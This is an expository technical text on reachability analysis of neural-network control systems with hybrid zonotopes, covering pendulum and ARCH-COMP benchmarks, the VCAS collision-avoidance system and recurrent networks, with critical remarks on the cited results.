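Zhang and Xu point out in their 2026 paper that forward analysis usually takes less computation for a safety check. Backward analysis needs a graph over the whole range of possible states, and the initial set is normally much smaller than that. In the example, both neurons are stable on the initial set [1/2, 1], so the first forward step needs no binary factor, whereas the backward graph needs two. Backward analysis is more useful after a safety check fails, because it finds all the initial states that cause the failure.

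### Nonlinear plants

Most physical systems are nonlinear. If a hybrid zonotope encloses the plant's behaviour between piecewise linear bounds, the same intersections still give sound reachable sets, but these sets are no longer exact, and the error can accumulate.

Suppose each step of the two-neuron loop can be off by up to 0.02 in either direction. The lower end of the reachable set falls by 0.02 at every step, because the controller does nothing below -1/2. The upper end settles at -0.48, where the controller corrects the error as fast as it arises. After 20 steps the set is [-1.4, -0.48] instead of [-1, -0.5]. How quickly errors build up therefore depends on the closed loop as well as on the enclosure of the plant.

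Siefert and colleagues base the calculation on sets of transitions. One set contains the plant's possible triples (x(k), u(k), x(k+1)), and another is the controller's graph. Intersecting them and dropping u leaves the closed loop's pairs (x(k), x(k+1)). This set only has to be computed once, after which each time step requires one intersection with the current reachable set.

The set of triples is hard to build directly. A pendulum has two state variables and one control variable, so a grid with 20 intervals per variable would have 8,000 cells, and every further variable would multiply this by 20. Functional decomposition avoids such a grid by giving intermediate results their own variables, so that each nonlinear function has only one or two arguments. For an inverted pendulum with angle x₁, angular velocity x₂ and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the approximate equations are

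x₁(k+1) = x₁ + x₂/10 + sin(x₁)/20 + u/200,

x₂(k+1) = x₂ + sin(x₁) + x₂cos(x₁)/20 + u/10.

The only nonlinear operations are sin(x₁), cos(x₁) and the product of x₂ and cos(x₁). Siefert and colleagues enclose each one with their vertex construction, then join the enclosures with generalized intersections. They also add a small box to cover the error of the approximate equations.

To estimate how this scales, they use Kolmogorov's theorem that any continuous function on a cube can be written as sums and compositions of functions of one variable. For a plant with four inputs and four outputs, their formula gives 144 such functions. With 21 points for each function, the enclosure would have 2,880 binary factors, while a grid over all four inputs would have 194,481 points. This bounds the size of the enclosure but not its error, because these functions can be too irregular to approximate well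 with 21 points. In practice, the decomposition comes from the plant's own formula.

### A neural controller for a pendulum

For their first test, Siefert and colleagues trained a controller with two hidden layers of ten neurons to imitate a nonlinear model predictive controller. Its output saturates at the torque limits. The initial set contains angles from -π to π and angular velocities from -0.1 to 0.1.

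| Set | Size | Time to build | Time to remove redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | (113, 45, 63) | about 0.03 s | 2 s |
| Controller | (76, 20, 56) | 4 s | 45 s |
| Closed loop | (184, 63, 117) | under 0.001 s | 35 s |

Computing the reachable set took an average of 5 milliseconds per step. But 15 steps would have added 945 binary factors, so Siefert and colleagues replaced the set with a simpler enclosure after every third step. Each replacement took about 49 seconds. Finding the smallest and largest angle and velocity at all 15 steps took 34 seconds in total, while plotting the sets took just over two hours.

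A second test used a pendulum benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The original task is to prove that a safety condition holds or find a violation, but Siefert and colleagues changed it to computing the reachable sets over one second, in 20 steps. The controller has two hidden layers of 25 neurons. The four tools in the competition's category for neural network control systems in 2022 and 2023 were CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and POLAR, none of which used hybrid zonotopes.

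The small initial set allows a range of 0.2 in both angle and velocity. The large one widens the range of angles to 1.

| Method | Small initial set | Large initial set |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | 312 s | 2,377 s |
| CORA | 0.5 s | Diverged after 0.6 s |
| JuliaReach | Under 1 s | Diverged in under 1 s |
| NNV | 2,086 s | Diverged, over 7,200 s |
| POLAR | 0.2 s | Stopped after 7 of 20 steps |

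"Diverged" means that the enclosure became too large to be useful. On the small set, every tool succeeded, and CORA was about 600 times as fast as the hybrid zonotope method. Siefert and colleagues describe their method as slower than the other tools on this set, but their figures show that NNV took more than six times as long as their method.

Only the hybrid zonotope handled the large set without splitting it. The comparison is less favourable to it if the other tools may split the set. NNV avoids divergence when the set is split into 160 parts, and if CORA could handle 160 parts at half a second each, it would finish in about 80 seconds instead of 40 minutes. Siefert and colleagues mention splitting as an option for all four tools but report no times for it. They also searched for better settings for the other tools on the large set and found none.

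The periodic simplification, which replaces the reachable set with a convex enclosure, took more than 96% of the hybrid zonotope's computation time. Building the sets and computing all 20 steps took 8 seconds. Skipping the simplification might not save all of that time, because the last set would then have 1,500 binary factors and every query about it would require solving an MILP of that size.

### Vertical collision avoidance

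The vertical collision avoidance system (VCAS) is another ARCH-COMP benchmark, and it combines networks with logical rules. It advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches at constant altitude. Each of the nine possible advisories has its own network, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The previous advisory determines which network runs next, and that network's largest output determines the new advisory. Most advisories then let the pilot choose from three accelerations.

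This mixture is difficult for tools designed for a single network and a smooth plant. According to Siefert and colleagues, in the 2022 and 2023 competitions CORA and JuliaReach simulated the system to search for unsafe trajectories, and POLAR did not support reachability analysis of it. NNV computed reachable sets, but it split the initial set and fixed the pilot's choice in advance to either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

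Hybrid zonotopes can use binary factors to represent the choice of network, which output is largest and the pilot's options. Siefert and colleagues first reduced the problem by working out which advisories can occur. They started from the advisory "clear of conflict", with the relative height between -400 and -100 and the vertical speed between -100 and 100. Each of the first three steps can lead to one new advisory. The fourth adds none, so five of the nine networks never run while the aircraft stays within these limits.

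The closed-loop set for the remaining four networks has size (2339, 842, 2049) and took 2.8 seconds to build. Computing the reachable sets and checking each one took another 0.8 seconds, excluding the preliminary analysis of the advisories. The checks showed that the system can reach an unsafe state.

This problem is much larger than the pendulum, with 842 binary factors in the closed-loop set, yet it took far less time. One reason may be that the solver can stop at the first unsafe trajectory it finds. If the system had been safe, the solver would have had to exclude every combination of binary values, so the result doesn't show that hybrid zonotopes can prove safety at this size.

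### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has its own memory. Each hidden layer combines the current output of the layer before it with its own output from the previous time step:

h(t, ℓ) = ReLU(W_h·h(t-1, ℓ) + W_x·h(t, ℓ-1) + v),

where t is the time step and ℓ the layer. A common way to analyse such a network is to unroll it into a feedforward network with one copy of every layer per time step. In 2026, Zhang and Xu instead carried the sets forward directly, for a closed loop in which one recurrent network imitates the plant and another acts as the controller.

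The sum inside the ReLU is difficult to handle because its two inputs, h(t-1, ℓ) and h(t, ℓ-1), both depend on the same initial state. A Cartesian product of their sets would lose this dependence, so a stable neuron could look unstable.

Zhang and Xu use a "constrained product" to prevent this. The set for the later hidden state already contains all the factors and equations of the earlier one. The constrained product stacks the two generator matrices over these shared factors and keeps a single copy of the equations, so both hidden states come from the same initial state. Applying it to the first and the current state gives the state-pair set, which contains all pairs (x₁, x_t). Intersecting the state-pair set with an initial set and keeping x_t gives the forward reachable set. Intersecting it with a target set and keeping x₁ gives the backward reachable set for all t - 1 steps at once.

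If the set of possible initial states has size (n_g, n_b, n_c), the state-pair set has size

(n_g + 4N_t, n_b + N_t, n_c + 3N_t),

where N_t is the number of unstable ReLUs up to time t. Avoiding unrolling therefore does not avoid growth over time, because a neuron that is unstable at several time steps gets a new binary factor each time.

The main experiment uses the recurrent networks for two carts and their controller, which have 12 hidden units in total. The numbers of unstable ReLUs for the states x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are 3, 5, 6 and 9. Computing x₅ from x₁ uses the hidden units four times, so only 9 of 48 hidden ReLUs are unstable.

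Zhang and Xu also chose a small unsafe region and computed all the initial states that lead into it at x₅. From these, they computed the forward sets in between to show how the unsafe trajectories develop. Their formula for the set of unsafe trajectories is a Cartesian product of the sets for each time step. This product includes sequences that combine states from different trajectories, so it is larger than the set of true unsafe trajectories defined earlier in the paper. Stacking the states over their shared factors, as in the double-integrator test, would keep only the true trajectories.

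The experiment also doesn't match the paper's assumption of a ReLU at the output. That ReLU would make every state after the first non-negative, but the second cart's velocity is negative throughout the unsafe region. The tested network presumably had a linear output layer, which the method can also handle.

The reachable sets are exact for the two networks but not for the carts, because the plant network only approximates the carts' equations. Without a bound on the approximation error, a proof for the networks does not carry over to the physical system. The enclosures of Siefert and colleagues include such a bound for a plant with known equations.
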